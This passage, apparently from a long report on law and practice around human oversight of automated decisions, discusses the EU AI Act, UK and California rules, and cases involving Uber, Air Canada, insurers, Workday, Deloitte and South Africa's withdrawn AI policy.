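The right does not cover critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, or high-risk systems built into regulated products. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published a commentary arguing that the right may have little practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of its equivalent in the GDPR. That seems fair for fully automated decisions, on which the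 Court has already given a demanding interpretation of the GDPR, but less so for decisions people make with an AI system's help.

Neither Article 26 nor Article 86 gives people a right to have someone reconsider the decision. An applicant who learns that an AI system played a large part in her rejection may still have to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or the employer's goodwill to have it reconsidered.

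### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems will apply later than planned. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members voted for new dates on 16 June 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and lifts must comply from 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

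Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, since updated) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by October 2026. Legal 500 warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool dating from November 2027 without taking on the Act's oversight duties, as long as the tool's design stays much the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

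The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26 and the rules on which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make stand-alone systems high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer would probably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

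### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, do not let a company avoid these duties by keeping a person in the process and describing its system as mere advice. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't take a system out of that class.

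The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines' position on human involvement follows closely from the Act's wording, so a company would take a considerable risk by counting on a reversal.

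The Act exempts some systems that fall within a listed high-risk use but play only a minor part in it, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work a person has already finished. Human involvement can matter indirectly here, because what people do alongside the system can help to show that its own task is minor. The provider must document its assessment that the system qualifies and register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour.

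The European Commission gives several examples from hiring. A tool that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and refers problems to staff can be exempt. A tool that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database for recruiters can also be exempt. A tool that scores applicants and presents the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk, even though recruiters may review, override or supplement its suggestions, because its ranking is a main input to their decision. It is enough that the tool appreciably influences the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

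Another example is closer to the failures that SCHUFA exposed. A background-check system labels applicants "low", "medium" or "high risk", and an employer with many applications excludes the "high risk" group before a caseworker opens their files. Human review is formally part of the process, but the label largely determines which applicants receive it. The draft classes the system as high-risk, and the exemption does not apply because the system profiles people.

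Two other ways of avoiding the rules are also unlikely to work. Under the draft, a shortlisting tool split into modules that each look harmless still counts as one system if their combined output influences decisions about people. The same applies to linked AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. An employer that gives a general-purpose chatbot the new purpose of ranking applicants may also take on the duties of a provider.

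The payment company is in a different position because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to the draft, the exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use, and it still applies if someone later uses the output in a credit assessment. Articles 14, 26 and 86 would therefore probably not apply to a model that only looks for suspicious transactions, although such a model can leave people unable to pay their rent. The GDPR is the more important law for the company's customers.

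### Tests in other places

The United Kingdom used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that allow organisations to take most significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

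Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The law does not set out the elements of "meaningful" involvement. Before issuing its 2026 guidance on automated decisions, the country's data regulator had advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. They also needed the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

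California is more precise. Its privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. A decision has human involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

- **Knowledge.** She knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
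- **Analysis.** She reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- **Authority.** She can make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis.

If any condition is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must generally also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring decisions are also exempt from the opt-out if the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

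Colorado has its own statute, SB 26-189, but a court order limits its enforcement. An Italian decree of October 2026 imposes a more drastic consequence for dismissals, which are void if no person decided them. Because a void dismissal has no legal effect, this rule could help a dismissed worker more than an explanation would.

The table compares the four sets of rules that apply across several sectors. The guidelines in the GDPR column come from the data protection authorities.

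| | GDPR | EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's knowledge | Competence to change the decision (guidelines) | Competence and training; ability to interpret the output | Part of "meaningful" involvement, with no separate test in the statute | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Reviewer's analysis | Considers all relevant data (guidelines) | Two people verify each remote biometric match; otherwise no duty to analyse every case | Part of "meaningful" involvement; the extent of profiling counts | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
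| Reviewer's authority | Can change the decision (guidelines) | Has authority, and can disregard, override or reverse the output | Part of "meaningful" involvement, with no separate test in the statute | Can make or change the decision |
| Notice to the person | That solely automated decisions take place | That a high-risk system makes or helps to make the decision | Information about the decision | Before the business uses the technology |
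| Explanation | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic | The logic and the outcome, on request |
| Appeal | Human intervention and a chance to contest, with exceptions | No review of the decision itself | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

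Outside the AI Act, the rights in the lower half of the table apply only when human involvement does not meet the requirements in the upper half. If a reviewer has the required knowledge and authority and does the required analysis, the decision counts as human and those rights do not apply. An organisation that claims human involvement is therefore also claiming that it owes people less, so courts have good reason to examine that claim closely.

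### A hiring manager who sees only the shortlist

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. An outside vendor's software scores their applications and sends the hiring manager the ten highest-scoring ones. She reads those ten CVs carefully, interviews five people and hires one. The company tells everyone else that "our hiring team" has considered their application.

California's three conditions lead to different results for different applicants. For the ten on the shortlist, the manager probably makes a human decision. She has authority and analyses the CVs and the interviews, so the remaining condition is that she knows what the scores mean, and they are easy to misread. If a "92% match" means that an applicant resembles people the company hired in the past, but the manager takes it as a 92% chance that he will do the job well, she fails the condition on knowledge.

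No human is involved in the decision to reject the other 390. The manager may understand the software perfectly and have full authority to add anyone to the shortlist, but however carefully she reviewed the ten, she has analysed nothing about these applicants and may not know their names. Under the GDPR, the company would struggle to deny that the software alone rejected them. After SCHUFA, the vendor might also be responsible for an automated decision, though that ruling did not concern hiring.

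Letting the manager open the full list in another tab would make little difference. If she never opens it, she has access and authority but has done no analysis, and scrolling past the names would not be much better. To decide on all 390 rejections herself, she would have to read the applications, which would take 13 hours at two minutes each. Reading them before seeing the software's scores would help, because she would then have her own opinion to compare with them.

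She could instead read the 40 applications just below the cut-off, which would take an hour and 20 minutes. She might find a good candidate whom the software narrowly rejected, and those 40 people would get a human decision, but the other 350 would not. Reading a random sample from the whole pile would be a better way to discover whether the software systematically marks down people who took time off to raise children, but the rejections would remain automated unless the company reopened them.

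The company might do better to admit that the rejections are automated and follow the rules for such decisions. It would tell applicants about the software, explain the main reasons for a rejection and offer a review by a person. If 20 of the 390 asked for a review and each took ten minutes, the manager would need less than three and a half hours. But only applicants who asked would get a review, and someone with a dozen other applications under way may not bother.

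In the EU, the company would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is doubtful, since few job applicants feel free to refuse. The authorities' guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but people can read 400. The Commission's proposed reform would make the contract exception easier to rely on here. The AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, unless the software was already on the market and its design had not significantly changed. The company would then need a competent person to oversee the software, whether or not the manager read any of the rejected applications.

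## Does human oversight reduce legal liability?

The company in the last example told rejected applicants that its hiring team had considered them. If one of them sued, the company would probably say the same in court. Whether that defense helped would depend on what the applicant sued over and what the company could prove. Courts have given weight to human review when a company could show what its reviewer did, but little weight when it could show only that it had a reviewer. In some lawsuits, the claim is based on the promise of human review.

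The argument that human oversight reduces legal liability rests on three claims. If a person has real involvement in a decision, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, so the company cannot break them. Reviewers also catch some errors before they do damage, so fewer people have a reason to sue. Reviews produce records that the company can use to show that it took care.

If an analyst at the payment company lifts a wrong freeze within an hour, the customer has little to claim for, even if the automated freeze was unlawful. If the analyst reviews the case carefully but wrongly keeps the freeze, the company has good evidence of care, but the customer still can't pay her rent. Evidence of care helps only against some claims. It matters most in negligence claims, where the claimant has to show that the company was careless, and usually less in claims for breach of contract.

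### Uber's two reviewers

Uber has twice defended its treatment of drivers by pointing to human review. The earlier dispute began when it closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information. The two also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, which summarises the first ruling, from March 2021.

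The lower court accepted this as human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), by the group that brought the case, adds that the reviewers worked at an office in Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications and knowledge clear. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.

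The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found that the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Uber's written procedure was stricter than many. It required two reviewers to agree and prohibited them from relying on the software alone. The court found too little evidence that the reviewers had followed this last rule, though it did not find that they had ignored it, and the lack of evidence counted against Uber. One undisputed interview helped Uber more than the protocol did. Holding an interview would not guarantee other companies the same benefit, however, since it would mean little if the interviewer had no power to change the result.

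The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold an explanation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. That order concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

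### The fine of August 2026

The second dispute was much more expensive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over events between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 French drivers had complained, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

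Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding on low ratings. Uber considers the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected. Low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

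The figure of 126 cases can also be used against Uber. An employee spending an hour on each case would have finished in a little over three weeks, so automating the decisions would have saved very little time. However, the figure doesn't cover the fraud suspensions, and the regulator has not published the total number of drivers affected.

Uber has appealed, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported on 4 November, and the fine could still fall. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. The article also cites an analysis that found that close to 40% of all announced GDPR fines, by value, have been annulled in court or are being challenged by companies. The regulator says Uber has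 since stopped the practice. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for the drivers, which would be in addition to any fine.

The temporary suspensions matter most to the payment company because its own freezes work the same way. If the decision survives the appeal, a company can't defend such a suspension by saying it was short or that a person made the final decision. The law firm Mills & Reeve concludes that a human must be available to step in when people feel automation has treated them unfairly. That may not be enough for a company with no legal ground for automating the decision, because the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at Uber's decisions "first".

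### Air Canada's chatbot

The Dutch regulator objected to how Uber decided to suspend drivers, and did not need to show that the drivers were innocent or good at their jobs. Most people who sue care more about the harm they suffered than about how the decision was made. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. He booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral and later applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

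Air Canada staff did deal with the customer's case. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted after several exchanges that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and a representative said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the airline still didn't pay him. It argued before the tribunal that he could have found the right information elsewhere on its website, and that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it.

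In February 2024 the tribunal found that the airline had negligently misled its customer. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline's staff got involved only after he had relied on the answer. They could still have prevented the lawsuit by paying him, so their involvement failed to help mainly because they decided not to.

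Earlier oversight might have helped. An employee who regularly compared a sample of the chatbot's answers with the fare rules could have found the mistake. Even if she had missed it, her records would have been relevant, because the tribunal based its decision on the airline's failure to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was a small claim, and the ruling does not bind other courts, but a large company would find it difficult to argue the opposite.

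### Insurers that promised a doctor's decision

Health insurers in the United States face lawsuits that center on human review. The plaintiffs say algorithms denied them care although their insurance promised a decision by medical staff. No court has yet decided whether this is true.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had built a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

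According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The tool's widely repeated "90% error rate" is based on these appeals and may overstate its errors, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The newsletter, which is critical of insurers, also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. If so, they may have had the formal authority to disagree with the tool but little freedom to do so.

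In February 2025 the judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the insurance plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the court let the plaintiffs demand documents on whether UnitedHealth had kept this promise. To show a breach, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that nH Predict is a bad tool, although they would still have to show how the breach harmed them.

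Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that on 9 March 2026 the court granted the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth must disclose, among other things, how it built the tool and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). By October the court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the families to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

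The parties to a lawsuit filed against Cigna in California in July 2023 dispute what a doctor has to do for a decision to be the doctor's own. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. It says that they denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials would have taken 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours if each review had taken six minutes.

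Cigna denies the allegations. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company had earlier called the press report behind the lawsuit "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the plaintiffs misunderstood how and when it uses PxDx.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to those benefits. But he let three of the six named plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. Courthouse News reports that he found that a reading of the plan under which it is enough that "a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. A US judge assumes at this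 stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors actually did. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people.

### Who answers for Workday's recommendations

The insurers made their own decisions, but many employers use hiring software from a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, also filed in California in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this and says that employers keep control of their hiring decisions.

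In July 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they had delegated to its software part of the job of rejecting applicants. He cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

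Human review may help less against such a claim than Workday's answer suggests. US law on age discrimination can cover a practice that puts older applicants at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. A recruiter who follows a biased ranking does not remove that disadvantage. To do so, she would have to notice the pattern and correct it, which is hard when she sees one application at a time. But if Workday could show that recruiters regularly considered the applicants its software ranked low, this would weaken the claim that the software had rejected them.

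### How reviews can count against a company

Oversight can also add to a company's legal risk, partly because courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's own knowledge. Suppose an analyst at the payment company lifts forty mistaken freezes in the same town and writes in the log that the new rule looks faulty. If the company leaves the rule in place for another month, the next customer's lawyer can use the note to argue that the harm was foreseeable and that the company chose to ignore it.

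A court can also find a company negligent for failing to discover a problem it should have known about, so the company is not necessarily safer if nobody looks. It would do better to make sure such notes reach someone who can change the rule, and to record what that person did about them.

The second risk comes from the review times in the logs, such as the 43 seconds recorded for every freeze at the payment company. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this kind of figure. Short times do not prove that reviewers failed to consider the cases, because some cases are obvious. That argument would be more convincing if the company's logs showed that reviewers spent longer on hard cases and sometimes overruled the system. After the Uber fine, National Law Review advised companies to document human reviews, but if reviewers routinely approve everything, those records may become evidence against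 the company.

A third risk is that the company describes its oversight falsely. Customers may reasonably rely on a help page that says "a specialist reviews every frozen account". If two reviewers properly check only 120 of the 1,000 freezes, that statement is untrue. US and EU consumer protection law prohibits companies from misleading customers in ways that matter to their choices. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case similarly allege that the company falsely told members that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

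The payment company could also lose its liability cover if it repeated the same false sentence in its insurance application, inventing a review process to look safer. In many countries, an insurer can reduce or refuse a payout if the customer misdescribed the risk. The company would be better off telling its customers and its insurer that the model freezes accounts by itself and that staff review some of them afterwards.

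### What records have to contain

Uber lost in 2023 largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. More logging would not necessarily have helped. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can answer a legal question only if it contains the facts on which the answer depends. An ordinary log shows what the system did, when it did it and whether its permissions allowed it, but not whether a person could have intervened. Two companies could have identical logs of a freeze even if only one had an analyst ready to lift it.

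For Janssen, the answer depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to intervene when the decision was made. The record must also classify events in terms that match the legal question. A court can do little with "Status changed to 4" unless the record also shows that status 4 cuts a customer off from her wages. The table applies this test to the Friday evening freeze that causes a customer's rent payment to bounce on Monday. Its last two rows go beyond Janssen's test to cover what the Amsterdam court found missing.

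| Question | What the record needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do to the person? | The type of decision and its effect | It froze a whole account that receives wages |
| Did someone have the power to stop it? | Who was on duty and what that person was allowed to do at that moment | An analyst who could lift the freeze without a manager's signature |
| Was there enough time? | When the case reached her and when the harm would occur | On her screen at 18:05 on Friday; rent due at 06:00 on Monday |
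| Was she able to judge the case? | Her training and the information she could see | Trained in May; the flight booking was visible |
| What did she do? | What she opened, whom she contacted, what she decided and why | Called the customer and lifted the freeze at 18:40 |

The company needs to store this information as it stood at the time, because a list of today's permissions does not prove what an analyst could do two years ago. The record should also show how many other cases she had that evening, since 60 hours is not much time if 800 customers are ahead in the queue.

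Janssen claims only that such information is necessary. A record that looks complete can still be false or selective, and a reviewer with enough authority and time can still make a bad decision. The argument is also untested. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer the same questions from different kinds of records, but has not published results. The argument is convincing for simple questions, such as whether anyone was on duty, but courts may be willing to infer the answer from staff rotas or witnesses when the log does not record it.

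A company's ability to defend itself also depends on how long it keeps its records. The AI Act requires system logs to be kept for at least six months, but the Dutch regulator fined Uber four years after the conduct had ended. A company that deletes everything after six months may comply with that rule but have no records left to use in its defense. Since the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, the company would have to justify a longer period, for example by the time customers have to sue.

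### When a system nobody can oversee is a defective product

Most of these disputes concern the organisation that used the system, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, and does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

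The change could resolve some of the uncertainty within companies about who is responsible. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust blindly that other companies were compliant. Three saw the provider or developer of an AI system as accountable for it, a view the directive partly supports.

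A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. These rules support the argument that a system nobody can oversee may be defective. Article 14 of the AI Act, the oversight duty for providers of high-risk systems, is partly meant to protect health and safety. If a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans gave doctors no way to see or correct its result, and a patient died after it missed a bleed, the family could argue that the tool violated Article 14 and that the court should therefore presume a defect.

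The family could not base this argument on Article 14 until August 2028, when it starts to apply to such a tool. Until then, they would have to rely on other safety rules or on what patients are entitled to expect. They would also have to show that the defect caused the death, which would be difficult if a doctor with full control over the tool would probably have missed the bleed too.

A product can lack human oversight without being defective. A car's airbag inflates in a fraction of a second, so nobody expects a person to approve it first. People can reasonably expect oversight where a person would have the time and knowledge to make the product safer. The argument that a product is defective is strongest when the manufacturer relies on human checks that the product's design makes impractical. If a manufacturer instructs doctors to verify every result but hides the information they need,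 a court could find that it should have foreseen that the doctors would not verify them.

Under the directive, another person's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If the brain-scan tool is defective and a radiologist carelessly approves its result, the patient can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

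The directive gives the payment company's customers much less. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a late fee or a missed rent payment. It also places liability on manufacturers, so a company that only uses a system is generally not liable unless it has substantially modified the system. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. A customer who loses money because of a mistaken freeze will therefore have to rely on her contract, the GDPR or national negligence law.

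## Does human oversight protect an organisation's reputation?

A customer with no claim worth taking to court can still close her account and tell her friends why. People who recommend human oversight to protect against this kind of loss often combine three claims: that reviewers stop embarrassing errors, that customers trust a company more when they know people check its AI, and that the public blames a company less for a mistake when a person was involved. At the payment company, any of these could be true without the others. For example, analysts who lift wrong freezes within an hour would prevent complaints even if no customer had heard of them, and a web page about "expert human review" might attract customers to a company whose experts missed every error.

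Reviewers can stop only the embarrassing errors they catch, and experiments can measure how many they catch. Public failures show only that errors can get past human approval, but two recent cases give a good idea of why. Researchers have studied blame in several experiments, but there is little evidence about trust before a failure.

### South Africa's AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list included works that did not exist. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had properly verified them. The news outlet News24 discovered the problem, and Malatsi later told Parliament that his department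 had learned of it from the press, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

Many people, including the Cabinet, had approved the draft. Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his feedback had been "very, very robust" from the first version. But his office had reviewed the substance and assumed the references were sound. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," he said in the same interview, quoted in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. He had assumed that honest officials would declare any use of AI. Extra layers of approval don't help if everyone checks the same thing, and trust in the people who did the earlier work can be why nobody checks the rest.

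DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more, and Malatsi spoke of up to six, so the reference list probably had about 60 entries. At five minutes each, one person could have checked them all in about five hours.

Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* that Malatsi and his department took full responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight". The department suspended two officials while it investigated. An editorial in Business Day observed that a week after the withdrawal hardly anyone cared which AI system had produced the references, because the blame had fallen on the minister. The newspaper gave him credit for withdrawing the document quickly, which suggests that an organisation's conduct after a failure can limit the damage, whether or not its oversight worked beforehand.

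The main harm from the withdrawal is a delay of about a year. iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* reports that the new version should reach the Cabinet in March 2027, and then only for approval to seek public comments. The World Bank also left South Africa off its 2026 map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal. The direct expense is small because the seven experts helping with the new draft are unpaid, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*.

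### Deloitte's two reports

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the Australian government's automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The government's contract with Deloitte was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed that it credited a colleague with a book on a subject outside her field. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* recounts that he found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge. He considered the quotation the most serious error because the government was relying on the report to learn whether it had complied with the law.

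The corrected version listed 127 works instead of 141. Jacobs reports in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that it also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte's staff had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the welfare system's software code with the rules. Deloitte said that human experts had reviewed the final content (NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*). If so, the experts missed errors that an outside reader recognised at once, though he knew the supposed author's work and they may not have.

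Deloitte refunded just over 97,000 dollars, a government spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the contract's value. The government kept the report's recommendations, although Rudge argued that nobody could trust them. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). By then, the partner in charge of the report was reportedly leaving the firm (Accounting Times, *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm*, 2025).

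Deloitte's second failure was a study of a merger of three universities, for which the state of Western Australia had paid it 166,000 dollars. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors* describes invented references and arithmetic errors. In one scenario, Deloitte added costs of 514 million and 145 million dollars and got 399 million instead of 659 million. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but the state still sought compensation.

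In November 2026 the state demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most of its government contracts for three months. HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* attributes the harsher response to the repeated errors. That makes sense, because a client has reason to doubt the assurance "our experts reviewed it" when hearing it a second time.

Other organisations with expensive reviewers have had similar trouble. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court for faulty citations, and in May the accounting firm EY withdrew a marketing study that cited a non-existent McKinsey report, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

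These cases don't show how often human sign-off fails. Newspapers don't report the invented references that reviewers delete before publication, so a collection of public failures makes reviewers look worse than they are. The cases do show that "review the report" was too vague an instruction, because it allowed everyone to skip the references. An instruction to "open every source and find the passage" would not have allowed that.

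### Trust before a mistake

Testing whether oversight attracts trust before anything goes wrong would require comparing customers' opinions of the same AI service with and without human reviewers. The closest result here comes from a preliminary study of 403 people in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021). Some participants read that an investment company reduced its clients' risks with strong algorithms, while others read that it did so with its employees. Nothing had gone wrong in either version. The company scored 5.55 for brand attitude with algorithms and 5.31 with employees, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Higher scores are more favourable in all these experiments.

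So relying on people brought the company no visible advantage. But the study compared people with algorithms, and no participant read about people checking an algorithm. The participants also had nothing at stake. Customers may value a reviewer much more when the decision concerns their own wages, which is the case that matters to the payment company.

A company that advertises human review gives people a standard to judge it by. After an error, a broken promise of human review can attract news coverage of its own, as the allegations against UnitedHealth and Cigna have.

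### How customers react to an algorithm's mistake

In eight experiments, Srinivasan and Abi studied how people react to a brand after a harmful error. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the error and others that employees had, but kept the stories otherwise the same. Participants usually reacted less negatively when the error was an algorithm's.

In the preliminary study, for example, other participants read that the investment company had lost its customers' money. Brand attitude was 4.55 when an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 when a financial manager was. Another experiment measured behaviour by letting 157 participants donate part of their 150-cent payment through an electronics retailer that had run a charity campaign with an offensive slogan about Covid-19. They gave an average of 21 cents when an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when managers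 had.

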